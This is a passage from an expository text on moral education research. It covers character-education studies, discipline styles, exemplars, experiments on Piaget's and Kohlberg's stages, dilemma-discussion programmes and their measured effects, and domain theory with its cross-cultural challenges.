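American schools had already tried moral training on a large scale. According to Fairchild (2006), a businessman offered a $20,000 prize in 1918 for the best method of character education in public schools, and by the end of the 1920s most school systems required some form of it. Most of the educators behind these programmes assumed that a child who became honest in the classroom would be honest elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne, a professor of religious education, and the psychologist Mark May tested this assumption with funding from John D. Rockefeller. They published their results in the three volumes of *Studies in the Nature of Character* between 1928 and 1930.

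For the volume on deceit, the researchers tested 10,865 pupils for an average of four hours each. The tests gave children chances to cheat that seemed undetectable. In some, pupils took a school test and later marked their own papers. The researchers had secretly recorded the original answers, so they could tell who had changed any. In others, children had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes shut, and a very good score meant that they had peeped. The researchers also let children report their own results in athletic contests, gave them tests to do at home without help, and handed out puzzle boxes containing coins that a child could keep.

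Honesty in one setting only weakly predicted honesty in another, with a correlation of about 0.2. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of that size means that about 60 of every 100 who cheated on the first would cheat on the second, compared with 40 of every 100 who had not. Results matched much more closely when the tests were similar. Fairchild reports that May concluded that habits are specific and transfer only to situations that have elements in common. For example, a girl might be used to doing her own sums without having a habit of honesty with coins.

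Hartshorne and May found that children who belonged to organisations that taught honesty were not reliably more honest than others. In one of these organisations, members who had belonged longer and held higher ranks cheated more. Children who attended Sunday school regularly did not cheat less either. Hartshorne and May concluded that urging children to be honest does not necessarily affect what they do. They had not assigned children to these programmes at random, so they could not rule out some benefit, but they would probably have noticed a large one. They also found that whole classes differed in how much they cheated, which suggests that a group's customs can matter more than its lessons.

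In 1963, the psychologist Roger Burton reanalysed the correlations, using the tests that gave the most consistent results. He found that a single general factor explained roughly 35 to 43 per cent of the variation in children's scores. He concluded that children have some general tendency to be honest that carries over from one temptation to the next, though few are simply honest or dishonest.

Single tests also make people look less consistent than they are. If each test of honesty correlates with every other at *r*, then the average of *n* tests correlates with the average of another *n* such tests at

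*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With nine tests and a correlation of 0.2, this gives 1.8 ÷ 2.6, or about 0.7. A child's record over many occasions therefore predicts her future record fairly well, even though one act predicts another poorly. This supports a modest version of character. It doesn't show that training produced the consistency, since the consistent children might just be more cautious by temperament or find the tests easier. Defenders of Aristotle can fairly add that he thought full virtue was rare and would not have expected it in ten-year-olds, so inconsistency among schoolchildren is hardly evidence against him.

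### Discipline with and without reasons

Hartshorne and May's results cast most doubt on general exhortation. Parents have a better opportunity when a child has just done something wrong and can see what came of it. Suppose Ruth goes off to play on a hot afternoon and forgets the rabbit's water. The American psychologist Martin Hoffman distinguished three ways her father might respond. He could shout at her or ban television for a week, which Hoffman called power assertion. He could turn away and say he doesn't want to talk to a girl who treats animals like that, which is love withdrawal. Or he could tell her, "It's been thirsty all afternoon because you forgot its water." Hoffman called this induction, but reason-giving discipline is a clearer name.

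In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein studied seventh-grade children around Detroit. They compared how parents disciplined the children with several signs of conscience, such as the guilt the children described when they completed stories about wrongdoing, and with how considerate their classmates thought they were. In middle-class families, children whose mothers gave reasons tended to do better on these measures, and children whose mothers relied on power tended to do worse. Love withdrawal had no consistent relation to the measures. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families, so it may not hold generally.

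Hoffman explained the effect of reason-giving as a sequence:

1. The parent puts enough pressure on the child to make her stop and listen, but not so much that she is too frightened or angry to take anything in.
2. The explanation draws her attention to the victim's distress, and she feels some of it herself.
3. It also tells her that she caused the distress, which turns her sympathy into guilt.
4. After many such occasions, she starts to feel guilty in advance, when she is only thinking of doing something harmful.
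5. She remembers what the message meant better than who gave it, so it comes to feel like her own.

The last step is relevant to Peters's paradox because it explains how a standard that came from outside might stop feeling external. But Ruth could forget where a prejudice came from in the same way, and she would be no wiser for it. The second step makes this kind of discipline more promising. When her father says that the rabbit is thirsty, she can see it drink. Like the batter, who can watch the ball, she has evidence that does not depend on anyone's approval.

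Later reviews have found effects in the direction Hoffman expected, but mostly small ones. Elizabeth Gershoff's 2002 review covered corporal punishment, the harshest form of power assertion. In five studies, physically punished children scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than other children on immediate obedience. Across fifteen studies, they scored about 0.3 standard deviations lower on measures of whether they had made moral standards their own, which would put the average punished child a little below the 40th percentile of the others. A 2021 review by Wong, Konishi and Kong found that children whose parents were warm and firm and explained their reasons tended to be more helpful, but the correlation was below 0.2. Because explanation was only one part of that parenting style, the correlation does not show the effect of explanation alone.

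Such correlations also do not show which way the influence runs. Parents can easily explain things to a child who listens, but may lose patience with one who kicks and screams. In 1986, Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney observed mothers of boys with serious behaviour problems and mothers of other boys. Each mother spent time with her own son and with boys from both groups. Both sets of mothers were more negative and gave more commands when with the difficult boys, so the boys were evidently influencing how adults treated them. A child's temperament can also affect which approach works. Grazyna Kochanska found that gentle discipline was associated with a stronger conscience in fearful toddlers, whereas a close relationship with their mother mattered more for fearless ones.

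Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing which children hear a reason. In a 1969 experiment by Ross Parke, young schoolboys heard an unpleasant noise when they touched certain attractive toys. Boys who had also been told that the toys might break were more likely to leave them alone when nobody seemed to be watching than boys who had heard only the noise. This shows that an explanation can still affect behaviour after supervision ends. But the boys faced the same toys in the same room, and the reason concerned damage to property, so the experiment does not show that a child will apply an explanation in a new situation.

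Rewards share a weakness with punishments. Vigani cites an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008), in which toddlers who had received a toy for helping an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing. Praise probably did no harm because the toddlers learned from it that they had done well, without coming to see help as something to exchange for a reward. If Ruth's parents paid her each time she fed the rabbit, she might keep it well fed but stop when they stopped paying.

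### People worth imitating

Children also learn from people they haven't been told to obey. Han's *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education?* describes two ways in which an admirable person might move them. They may compare themselves with the person and want to close the gap, or they may feel elevation, the warm feeling people get from witnessing great goodness. Han also distinguishes emulation from imitation. A child who imitates her grandmother copies what she does, such as taking soup to the man next door. If the child emulates her, she works out the purpose of the visit, and may see that a neighbour who dislikes soup would prefer company.

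The evidence on exemplars is mainly about motivation. In a 2010 study by Simone Schnall and colleagues, people who had watched an uplifting film clip spent about twice as long helping an experimenter with a tedious task as people who had watched a comedy. Han and colleagues (2017) found that undergraduates did more voluntary service after reading about people whose goodness seemed within reach than after reading about extraordinary ones. In a second study, in middle-school classes, examples of admirable classmates or other peers worked better than historical figures. Extraordinary people may seem too far ahead for the comparison to be encouraging. These studies do not show that exemplars improve judgement, since a person can be moved to help more without getting better at seeing what help someone needs.

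Han supports the case for moral exemplars with research on artificial intelligence, where systems that learn from examples handle irregular problems better than systems that follow hand-written rules. The comparison is suggestive, but a machine's training examples may include thousands of ordinary or bad responses, whereas a moral exemplar is a person whom somebody has picked out as good. That choice can pass on the chooser's blind spots. Fairchild describes *The Blue Book of Character Stories*, which Georgia's school superintendent wrote for all the state's schools in the early twentieth century. Its first story presented the Confederate general Robert E. Lee as the model of a gentleman. The book offered only one female example of virtue and no one from any American minority, although Georgia had the largest Black population of any state.

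Suppose that Ruth, now ten, passes a neighbour's dog panting on a chain in the sun. If she fed her rabbit for money or to avoid a row, that training gives her no reason to stop, because nobody will pay her and her father isn't there. A habit of checking water bowls could carry over, since the dog has one too. But if she also learned what thirst was like for the rabbit, she could help a classmate who had forgotten his lunch, even with no bowl to remind her. The evidence makes this difference plausible but doesn't measure it directly, because most of these studies tested children in familiar situations or asked other people what the children were like. They provide even less evidence about what Ruth would do if her parents told her that the dog was none of her business.

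## Experiments that set teaching against development

In 1963, the psychologists Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald tried to change how children judged stories like Piaget's about the broken cups. According to Piaget, children shift from judging by damage to judging by motive as they learn to cooperate with other children, and they should not shift back. Bandura had already shown that children copy aggressive adults. He thought they might learn how to judge in a similar way, and that an adult could move them in either direction.

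### Copying an adult's judgement

Bandura and McDonald chose 36 children who mostly judged by damage and 48 who mostly judged by motive. Some of them took turns judging new stories with a woman who always judged in the way the child usually did not. The experimenter praised her answers and also praised some of the children when they agreed with her. Other children never met the woman but received praise whenever they departed from their usual way of judging. Afterwards a different experimenter took each child to another room and read out more stories.

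The children who had listened to the woman moved towards her way of judging and kept to it in the other room, whether or not anyone had praised them. Praise without her example had little effect. Utech (1971), in *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments*, thought the most significant result was that both kinds of children moved by about the same amount. Piaget could accept that a child might start to consider motives a little early, but not that a child who already considered them could stop after an hour with a stranger.

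Philip Cowan, Jonas Langer, Judith Heavenrich and Marjorie Nathanson repeated Bandura and McDonald's experiment in 1969 because they thought it was an unfair test of Piaget's theory. They objected that about a fifth of the children's initial answers had gone the other way, so the children may already have been changing. Bandura and McDonald had also tested the children straight away, and had counted only which boy a child called naughtier, not the child's reasons. Cowan and his colleagues included children with firmer views, tested some of them two weeks later and scored their reasons as well. They got nearly the same results. They claimed that children moved more easily towards judging by motive than away from it, but Bandura pointed out that they had based this only on looking at a graph.

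Utech's own experiment, at two Lutheran schools in Chicago, partly settled that point. He picked 100 children aged six to ten, half of whom clearly judged by damage and half by motive. Eighty of them took turns judging stories with a woman who used the opposite standard. She gave half of these children only her verdicts and the rest her reasons too. About three weeks later, Utech read all the children ten new stories. Each row of the table gives the average for twenty children.

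| Children's first way of judging | What the woman gave | Judged by motive before (of 10) | Judged by motive three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| By damage | Verdicts only | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| By damage | Verdicts and reasons | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| By motive | Verdicts only | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| By motive | Verdicts and reasons | 8.5 | 6.0 |

The other twenty children, who heard the stories without the woman, hardly changed. When Utech later explained the experiment to their classes, nearly all the children said they were sure she had not influenced them.

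Children who at first judged by damage moved more than twice as far as those who at first judged by motive. Utech also concluded that hearing reasons helped only in the direction Piaget considered mature. This second conclusion is less certain, because the children who judged by motive also moved somewhat further when they heard reasons, and with twenty children in a group he could not tell whether this was due to chance.

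Both camps can explain why it was easier to move children towards judging by motive than away from it. A constructionist will say that these children were already developing in that direction. Bandura suggested that parents start to reward children for considering motives once they seem old enough, so the woman in the experiment has to overcome years of rewards to change the judgments of a child who already judges by motive.

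Bandura and Turiel also disagree about what changed. For Bandura, a child who applies a way of judging to new stories, gives reasons to match and keeps it up for weeks has learned that way of judging, and the word "structure" refers to nothing beyond that. Turiel replied that the children had only gone along with an adult to win approval, and that their underlying thinking had not changed. Utech's results count against part of this, since his approval made no difference. But the same man read the children the stories every time, and children can want to please an adult who never praises them.

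These stories cannot settle the argument because each has two possible answers, and each answer goes with one obvious reason. A child who has learned to pick whoever was up to mischief will sound just like a child who has rethought blame. Nelson's three-year-olds already considered both motive and outcome, so the woman may only have shown the children which of two familiar considerations adults wanted them to use. In that case, the children acquired little by either route. Asking them afterwards about something quite different, such as a broken promise or an unfair punishment, would have been more revealing.

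### Reasoning one and two stages higher

Kohlberg's dilemmas are better for this purpose because people can defend either verdict at any stage. Turiel used this in an experiment published in 1966, with 44 boys aged twelve and thirteen. He first interviewed each boy to find his main stage. Later he asked the boy to act out new dilemmas, playing a character who goes to two friends for advice. Turiel played the friends and gave one argument for each side. Depending on the boy's group, both arguments came from one stage below his own, one above or two above. A fourth group did no acting. A week later Turiel interviewed all the boys again.

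The boys took up more of the reasoning from one stage above their own than from two stages above or one below. They had heard both verdicts, so they could not have done this by copying one. The result fits Kohlberg's theory but gives little reason to prefer it, because the changes were small, the groups had about eleven boys each, and any teacher would expect pupils to learn less from a lesson that is too hard for them.

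In 1969, Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg gave fifth- and eighth-graders written advice from several stages and asked them to repeat it in their own words. The children had little trouble with reasoning below their own stage. They did worse with the next stage up, and worse again two stages up, where they often simplified the advice. For example, a boy might read that nobody could rely on the law if people broke it whenever they had a good cause, and report that Heinz shouldn't steal because he'd get caught. Constructionists predict this kind of failure, but the experiment measured only how children understood an argument on the day, since Rest and his colleagues were not trying to change anyone's stage.

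In 1982, the Canadian psychologist Lawrence Walker published an experiment with 101 children from grades five to seven. Like Turiel, he exposed different children to reasoning below their stage, one stage above it or two stages above it. He tested them again after one week and after seven weeks. Children who heard reasoning one or two stages above their own advanced, but only to the next stage. Those who heard reasoning below their stage did not regress.

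Some of the best evidence for construction comes from children who hear arguments two stages above their own and move up only one. Suppose a girl at stage 2, who thinks Heinz should steal the drug because his wife might return the favour, hears only stage 4 arguments about his marital duty and the need to uphold the law. A week later she gives a stage 3 argument, that a loving husband would not stand by and watch his wife die. Nobody in the experiment had told her that, so if she worked it out herself, it counts as construction even by the strict definition.

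She might have reached her answer in two other ways. She could easily have half remembered an argument about marriage vows and repeated it as one about love, and the scorer would then count a garbled stage 4 answer as stage 3. She has also heard people talk about love and loyalty all her life, so the session may just have prompted her to use an argument she had picked up at home. Walker's comparison groups show that everyday life did not move children this far in the same few weeks, but they do not show that she got the idea from the higher reasoning rather than being prompted by it to use an idea she already had.

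Two years earlier, Walker had found that stage 3 arguments moved children from stage 2 to stage 3 only if they could already reason fairly abstractly and see a situation from a third person's point of view. This supports the view that people must be ready for an argument before it can change their reasoning. It also fits what Boyd wrote about testimony, that a prepared hearer can learn from a sentence that would teach someone else nothing.

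In these experiments, nobody got children to skip a stage. But a short session of role-play is a weak attempt at teaching. A defender of transmission would want to see what a stage 2 child could do after a year of good lessons at stage 4.

### From experiments to classrooms

Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, turned the idea into a way of teaching. Snarey and Samuelson list discussing dilemmas as one of Kohlberg's three methods of moral education, alongside the use of moral exemplars. Blatt told a class a story and let the children argue about it. In one story, which Crain retells, Mr Jones has to get his badly injured son to hospital, and takes a stranger's car by force when the stranger refuses to lend it. When a child gave an argument one stage above what most of the class were using, Blatt supported it and helped the others understand it. Once they seemed to understand, he moved on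 to the next stage.

Blatt and Kohlberg published two studies of the method in 1975. In the first, a small Sunday-school class of eleven- and twelve-year-olds met weekly for twelve weeks, and 64 per cent of the children moved up a full stage. The second covered several classes of younger and older pupils in public schools, whose gains were smaller but still present a year later. Groups that discussed the same stories without an adult leader gained less than groups with one. Crain says later attempts to repeat the first result usually produced a gain of a third of a stage or less.

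Blatt was an enthusiast who led the discussions himself, and he scored the interviews by a method that Kohlberg later replaced. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977), in *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers*, tried Blatt's discussions with ordinary teachers. Students advanced substantially in some classrooms but not in others. Classes were more likely to advance if they held more discussions or if their students began at a wider range of stages.

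Blatt's practice of answering children with reasoning one stage above their own became known as the "+1 convention". *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* treats it as a particularly controversial part of moral discussion. The convention is hard for teachers to follow, because they have to identify the stage of a child's remark and think of a reply one stage higher before the discussion moves on. Marvin Berkowitz, John Gibbs and John Broughton found in 1980 that students gained most from a partner who was only about a third of a stage ahead, which suggests that a full stage may not be necessary.

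### What the speakers do with each other's reasons

Berkowitz and Gibbs then studied the discussions themselves. They had pairs of undergraduates discuss dilemmas, interviewed them before and after, and compared the pairs in which somebody advanced with the pairs in which nobody did. They were looking for what they called transactive discussion, in which one speaker reasons about the other's reasoning. For example, a student might say, "If his promise to his wife settles it, then he could never break a promise to the druggist either," rather than answer every argument by repeating that life matters more than money. Berkowitz and Gibbs separated remarks that extend or criticise the other person's reasoning, as this student's does, from remarks that only restate it or ask about it.

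Berkowitz and Gibbs reported in 1983 that talk in which speakers worked on each other's reasoning was more common in the pairs where somebody advanced. This fits Piaget's view, since each speaker has to deal with a problem that the other has found in her thinking. But Berkowitz and Gibbs did not tell anyone how to talk, so the students who could analyze an argument may have been the ones who were about to advance anyway.

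Researchers have rarely been able to control how parents talk to their children. Leveroni (1983) searched the literature and found no programme that taught parents to use reason-giving discipline. Walker and John Taylor (1991) therefore observed families as they were. They recorded 63 children, from first grade to tenth, each discussing a standard dilemma and one from the child's own life with both parents. They interviewed the children again two years later.

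The children who advanced most tended to have parents who asked for their opinions, checked that they had understood them, encouraged them, and offered somewhat higher-level reasoning of their own. Children advanced least when their parents lectured them or attacked their arguments. The way a family discussed the child's own dilemma predicted the child's progress better than the way they discussed the standard one.

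Criticism went with progress between students but with a lack of progress at home. Piaget could explain the difference, since a friend's objection is something to answer, whereas a parent's may sound like an order to change one's mind. That is a reasonable guess, but the children may also have influenced their parents. It is easy to ask patient questions of a child who gives interesting answers, and parents may lecture a child because questions got them nowhere.

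### Lind's method

Lind, who devised the Moral Competence Test, dropped the +1 convention altogether. In the Konstanz Method of Dilemma Discussion, which he named after his university, the teacher never supplies a better argument. A session takes about an hour and a half and goes roughly like this:

1. The teacher tells a story about someone who has made a hard decision, and the students work out why it was hard for him.
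2. They vote on whether he was right.
3. Each side collects its reasons in small groups.
4. The two sides debate. Anyone may say anything about the arguments but may not pass judgement on a person, and whoever has just spoken chooses the next speaker from the other side.
5. Each student says which of the other side's arguments was best.
6. They vote again and talk about what they have learned.

Because the teacher only enforces the rules, any better argument has to come from the students. This makes the method a fairer test of construction than Blatt's, although students can still learn good arguments from each other.

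Lind reports good results from his own work, but a trial by Kriaučiūnienė and Lind in Vilnius, described in *Ethics in Progress*, was less impressive. Thirty first-year students of childhood pedagogy took part during an English course. Their C-scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how far people rate arguments by their quality rather than by which side they support, rose by an average of 1.8 points. Kriaučiūnienė and Lind found this encouraging because a control group did not change, and they blamed the small gain on a teacher who had not completed the training. With so few students, though, a difference of 1.8 points could easily be chance. Their explanation is also too convenient, because it could be used to excuse almost any disappointing result from a teacher whom Lind had not certified.

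Larger gains are also hard to interpret. In Step 5, students practise finding merit in arguments against their own opinion, and they then do the same thing on paper in the test. Lind would say this is the ability he wants them to have, and it is worth having, but a higher score may only mean that they have got better at an exercise. We would have learned more from the trial if someone had watched how the students behaved in their next real quarrel.

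### How large the effects are

A 1985 review by Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma covered 55 studies of moral education programmes. All the studies used the Defining Issues Test, in which people rank short items by how much they matter to a dilemma. Programmes built on discussing dilemmas produced a gain of about 0.41 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). Personal development programmes, in which students reflected on themselves and their relationships, produced a gain of about 0.36. Academic courses in subjects such as history or law produced only about 0.09, as did programmes of any kind that lasted less than three weeks. Adults gained more than schoolchildren.

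A gain of 0.41 standard deviations would take an average student past about two-thirds of the students who had no programme, while a gain of 0.09 would barely change her position. If scores have a standard deviation of about 15, the gain from discussion is only around six points out of 100. A student could gain that much by ranking first, in one of the six dilemmas, a postconventional item that she had previously left unranked.

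The two kinds of programme differed in much more than whether students discussed or listened, so the better results of the discussion programmes do not by themselves show that construction works better than instruction. The discussion programmes usually aimed to improve moral reasoning, and spent their time on stories much like those in the test. Many of the courses had other aims, such as teaching history, so a lack of improvement in their students' moral judgement does not show that instruction cannot improve it.

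Students who spend a term on dilemmas may also learn which arguments sound advanced. Conservative students in Emler's study raised their scores just by answering as a radical would, so a student can score higher without having developed. Hofmann and colleagues also found no clear order of stages in answers to this test, so a higher score is weak evidence that a student has moved up a stage.

Later reviews have mostly covered character education, a broader field that includes lessons on virtues, work on social skills and changes to how a school is run. The most comprehensive review, published by Mitch Brown and colleagues in the *Journal of Moral Education* in 2023, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is close to the earlier figures, but it averages over so many methods and outcomes that it does little to explain how children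 learn.

All such averages are probably too high, because a researcher who tries out her own programme on two classes may write up the study only if it finds an effect, even one due to luck. The best protection is a large trial that someone has promised to report whatever the result. The research arm of the US Department of Education ran such a trial and published it in 2010. It randomly assigned 84 elementary schools either to carry on as usual or to adopt one of seven programmes for social and character development. After three years, the programmes had on average made no difference to the children's behaviour, social skills or schoolwork. The trial shows that adding a packaged programme to an ordinary school achieves much less than the small studies suggest. It does not show that teaching character is useless, because many of the schools that carried on as usual were already doing so in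 some form.

Few researchers have tested whether better moral reasoning leads to better conduct. In 1986, Jack Arbuthnot and Donald Gordon published a study of 48 teenagers whose teachers considered them badly behaved. Half of them discussed moral dilemmas once a week for four or five months. Their reasoning advanced compared with that of the others, and they got into less trouble at school and with the police. But William Niles, in a study of delinquent boys published the same year, found that discussion improved their reasoning and not their behaviour. Both studies were small, and their conflicting results on behaviour leave the question open. Hartshorne and May had earlier found that children who knew it was wrong to cheat did it anyway.

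### Discussion also contains telling

The experiments rule out some simple views. Bandura and McDonald showed that adults can change how children judge just by judging differently in front of them, so children don't need months of argument with friends before their answers shift. Walker's results are hard to reconcile with the opposite view, that children simply absorb whatever reasoning they hear. If that were true, children who heard reasoning two stages above their own should have adopted it, but they adopted different reasoning.

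Explaining why discussion works, when it does, is much harder. A pupil in Blatt's class disagreed with other children but also heard them give better arguments than hers, which Blatt then repeated and explained. A constructionist will therefore credit the disagreement, while a transmission theorist will credit the explaining. The finding that classes with a wide range of stages advance more supports both views, because these classes have more to argue about and more people worth learning from. Similarly, the parents in Walker and Taylor's study who asked good questions also presented higher-stage reasoning.

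A few of the results begin to separate the effects of teaching from those of development. Blatt's leaderless groups had disagreement but no adult, and they gained less than those led by an adult. Students in the 1980 study gained less from a partner at their own level than from one slightly ahead. So disagreement between equals seems not to be enough, or at least to be less effective, and someone needs to have a better argument. But the partner was only a third of a stage ahead, and a partner who was further ahead did not help more. If the students had simply been adopting what they heard, they should have learned more from the more advanced partner.

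A further test would need three classes. One would hear the arguments in a clear lecture, another would meet the same arguments in debate, and a third would debate without access to better arguments than those its students already had. A year later, an interviewer who did not know which class each student had been in would question them all about problems that none of the classes had covered. If the lecture class did as well as the debaters, constructionists would have little reason to prefer discussion. If the third class also did well, it would be very hard to attribute its success to instruction, since nobody had given those students better arguments.

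## Whether children work morality out or absorb it from their culture

Turiel, who had earlier tested Kohlberg's stages on twelve-year-olds, argued from the mid-1970s that much younger children can already tell morality from custom, because they meet the two in different kinds of event. Kohlberg and Piaget had both believed that small children have a single idea of wrongness, roughly whatever adults forbid or punish, and learn the distinction only later.

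Psychologists call Turiel's account domain theory. Turiel and Banas (2020), in *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, name three domains. Moral rules concern welfare, justice and rights. Conventional rules, such as calling a teacher by her surname, help a group run smoothly but could have been different. Personal matters, such as whom to play with, are up to the child, so she may deny that anyone should make rules about them.

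### Hitting and pyjamas

Suppose an interviewer tells four-year-old Leah about a boy who hits another child and a boy who wears his pyjamas to school. The interviewer then asks her questions like those in the encyclopedia article *Moral Domain Theory*, and she gives typical answers for her age.

| Question | Hitting | Wearing pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it all right to do this? | No | No |
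| What if the teacher had no rule against it? | Still wrong | Then it's all right |
| What about at another school, where they allow it? | Still wrong | All right there |
| Could the teachers change the rule? | No | Yes |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts him | You're supposed to wear your clothes |

The interviewer may also ask whether hitting would be wrong if nobody punished it. If Leah says yes, she is not reasoning the way Kohlberg expected a child at stage 1 to reason. How severely she would punish each boy matters less, because people punish breaches of both kinds of rule.

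According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children answer questions about moral and conventional violations differently by their fourth birthday, and researchers have found the same pattern in several countries and religions. *Young children's behavioral and emotional responses to different social norms violations* summarises Judith Smetana's 1981 finding that three- and four-year-olds thought hitting was more serious than eating in class and deserved more punishment, and that its wrongness depended less on there being a rule. In 1984 Smetana and her colleagues reported that abused and neglected preschoolers drew the distinction too, which is hard to explain if children learn what is wrong mainly from their parents' example.

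These results are strong evidence against the claim that small children think about all rules in the same way, but weaker evidence that children work out the difference for themselves. Leah has probably been to school on a day when pyjamas were allowed, but never on a day when hitting was, so adults may have taught her which rules have exceptions.

Children's answers on the test may also depend on more than the kind of rule. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children stopped distinguishing the two kinds when the examples seemed equally serious. In *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status*, Nobes and Pawson questioned 129 children aged four to nine, who thought it almost as wrong for a child to change an adult's rule as to change a moral one. So respect for authority influences children's answers more than the table suggests. But how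 readily children defer to others also depends on the issue. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes an experiment in which preschoolers watched two children their own age give an opinion. The older ones were less likely to go along with them about hitting than about a boy wearing nail polish.

### What happens after a child hits someone

Larry Nucci and Turiel went into preschools around Santa Cruz, California, to find out where the distinction might come from. When a child broke a rule, one researcher recorded what happened and how people responded, while another interviewed a child who had seen it. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976) reported on 98 events from the first four schools. A judge classified 48 as moral, because somebody suffered an injury or loss, and 50 as conventional.

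Excluding one Montessori school, where teachers did not intervene in moral events, children responded to 82.5 per cent of the moral events and adults to 37.5 per cent. The children who responded were nearly always the victims, who cried, shouted or hit back. When a child broke a convention, almost only adults responded, usually with an order or a request, and they seldom explained what the rule was for. Adults were about equally forceful in response to both kinds of event. One teacher told a boy who had drawn on something that he would have to scrub it with Ajax after school.

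Nucci and Turiel argued that children build the categories of moral and conventional rules from different experiences. If Leah pushes Omar off a swing, she sees him cry and hears him complain. If she comes to school in pyjamas, a teacher tells her to get dressed, but nobody is hurt.

Nucci and Turiel (1978) reported on all ten schools, and the results were slightly less clear-cut than in the early report. The children interviewed agreed with the researchers' classification 83 per cent of the time, compared with 43 of 46 cases earlier. Children and adults now responded equally often to moral events, which weakens the suggestion that children learn about morality mostly from each other. The adults' responses to moral events also often included instruction. In the 1976 sample, about half of them gave a reason concerning the person affected, and in 39 per cent the adult encouraged the victim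 to tell the other child how he felt. A teacher who does this is using something very like Hoffman's reason-giving discipline, so a transmission theorist can explain the same observations.

Turiel described what he thought the child does for herself. Leah connects Omar's pain with pain she has felt. She considers why someone pushed him, compares what happened with what would have happened if nobody had, and sees that the alternative would have been better. She concludes that people ought not to push each other off swings. She needs no adult to tell her this, although Turiel did not deny that adults often do.

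The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this leaves much unexplained. Leah might prefer that Omar not be hurt but still want the swing more. Even if she thinks it would be better for him not to be hurt, it doesn't follow that she ought not to hurt him. Anna's story had the same gap between predicting that Tom would be angry and understanding what she owed him.

Shaun Nichols, an American philosopher, proposed that children learn both kinds of rule from other people, but that strong feelings support some of these rules. The distress of a child who has been hit upsets us, so the rule against hitting seems to hold whatever the teacher says. To test this, Nichols used a rule about something disgusting rather than harmful. People judged that a dinner guest should not spit in his water before drinking it, even if his hosts allowed spitting. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues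 repeated the experiment in 2009, 71 per cent of participants thought the spitting affected the other guests badly, and these participants were more likely to say that the hosts' permission made no difference. Nichols's example was therefore not as harmless as he had assumed, although feelings could still help children notice harm.

Audun Dahl, a psychologist in the constructivist tradition, studied younger children. The evidence that babies already prefer helpful puppets is disputed, but by their first birthday infants help and hit people more and more often, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (2016), Dahl observed 26 infants at home for two and a half hours at 14, 19 and 24 months. He compared how mothers responded when the infants used force against someone, put themselves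 in danger, or caused inconvenience.

Mothers were firmest about harm to others. They more often held the child back or gave a direct order, and less often distracted her, softened the message or gave in. The infants obeyed most readily when they had hurt somebody, and protested most against the other prohibitions. A toddler may therefore find that her mother will bargain over thrown porridge but not over pulling her brother's hair.

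This complicates Nucci and Turiel's account because it suggests that adults mark harm as special well before children reach preschool. A child could learn to treat harm as special from her mother's refusal to compromise, or her brother's screams could help her understand why her mother is so firm. Killen and Dahl (2021), in *Moral Reasoning Enables Developmental and Societal Change*, argue that reasoning about disagreements drives moral development from childhood onwards. To find out what toddlers learn from their disagreements, researchers would need to study families who are as firm about throwing porridge as about pulling hair. They would then have to ask the children a few years later whether throwing porridge is wrong everywhere.

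### The widow who ate fish

If children sort rules by whether anyone gets hurt, people everywhere should put roughly the same acts in the moral domain. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller challenged this prediction in "Culture and Moral Development", a chapter of *The Emergence of Morality in Young Children* (1987). They interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, an Indian temple town, and from Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, Chicago's university neighbourhood.

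The American and Indian participants both thought it morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. The Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father died, or with a widow eating fish two or three times a week. The Indians considered both to be serious wrongs, and did not treat the rules against them as customs that a community could change. Shweder and his colleagues found hardly any rules that their Indian participants regarded as mere conventions, and concluded that culture transmits even the distinction between morality and convention.

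Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same volume that the two groups disagreed about facts. The people of Bhubaneswar believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish was a "hot" food that would arouse the widow's desires, and that if she then slept with a man, she would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. Anyone in Chicago who believed this might also condemn the widow for eating fish.

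This is a good reply to the claim that the two groups have different moral concerns, but it gives less support to Turiel's account of how children acquire their verdicts. Leah can see Omar crying beside the swing, but no child could find out about the husband's spirit by watching a widow eat fish; somebody has to tell her. So even if a child works out for herself that causing suffering is wrong, her verdict on the widow depends on what she learns from her elders.

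The reply also makes domain theory harder to test, because for almost any forbidden act, someone might believe that it causes harm. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, with Koller and Dias, therefore questioned 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities for *Affect, Culture, and Morality* (1993). They described acts that were offensive but apparently harmless, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it, and asked whether anyone was hurt, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be acceptable in a country where it was customary.

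People in Recife, the poorer Brazilian city, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral wrongs. But social class made a bigger difference than country, and poorer people condemned the acts more in all three cities. If culture explains the results, it must include differences between social classes within the same city.

Domain theorists can fairly object that Haidt and his colleagues did not ask whether an authority could permit the act, and that people also punish breaches of convention. In studies published in 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues used questions much closer to Turiel's. They still found that people treated many acts as moral wrongs while saying the acts harmed nobody.

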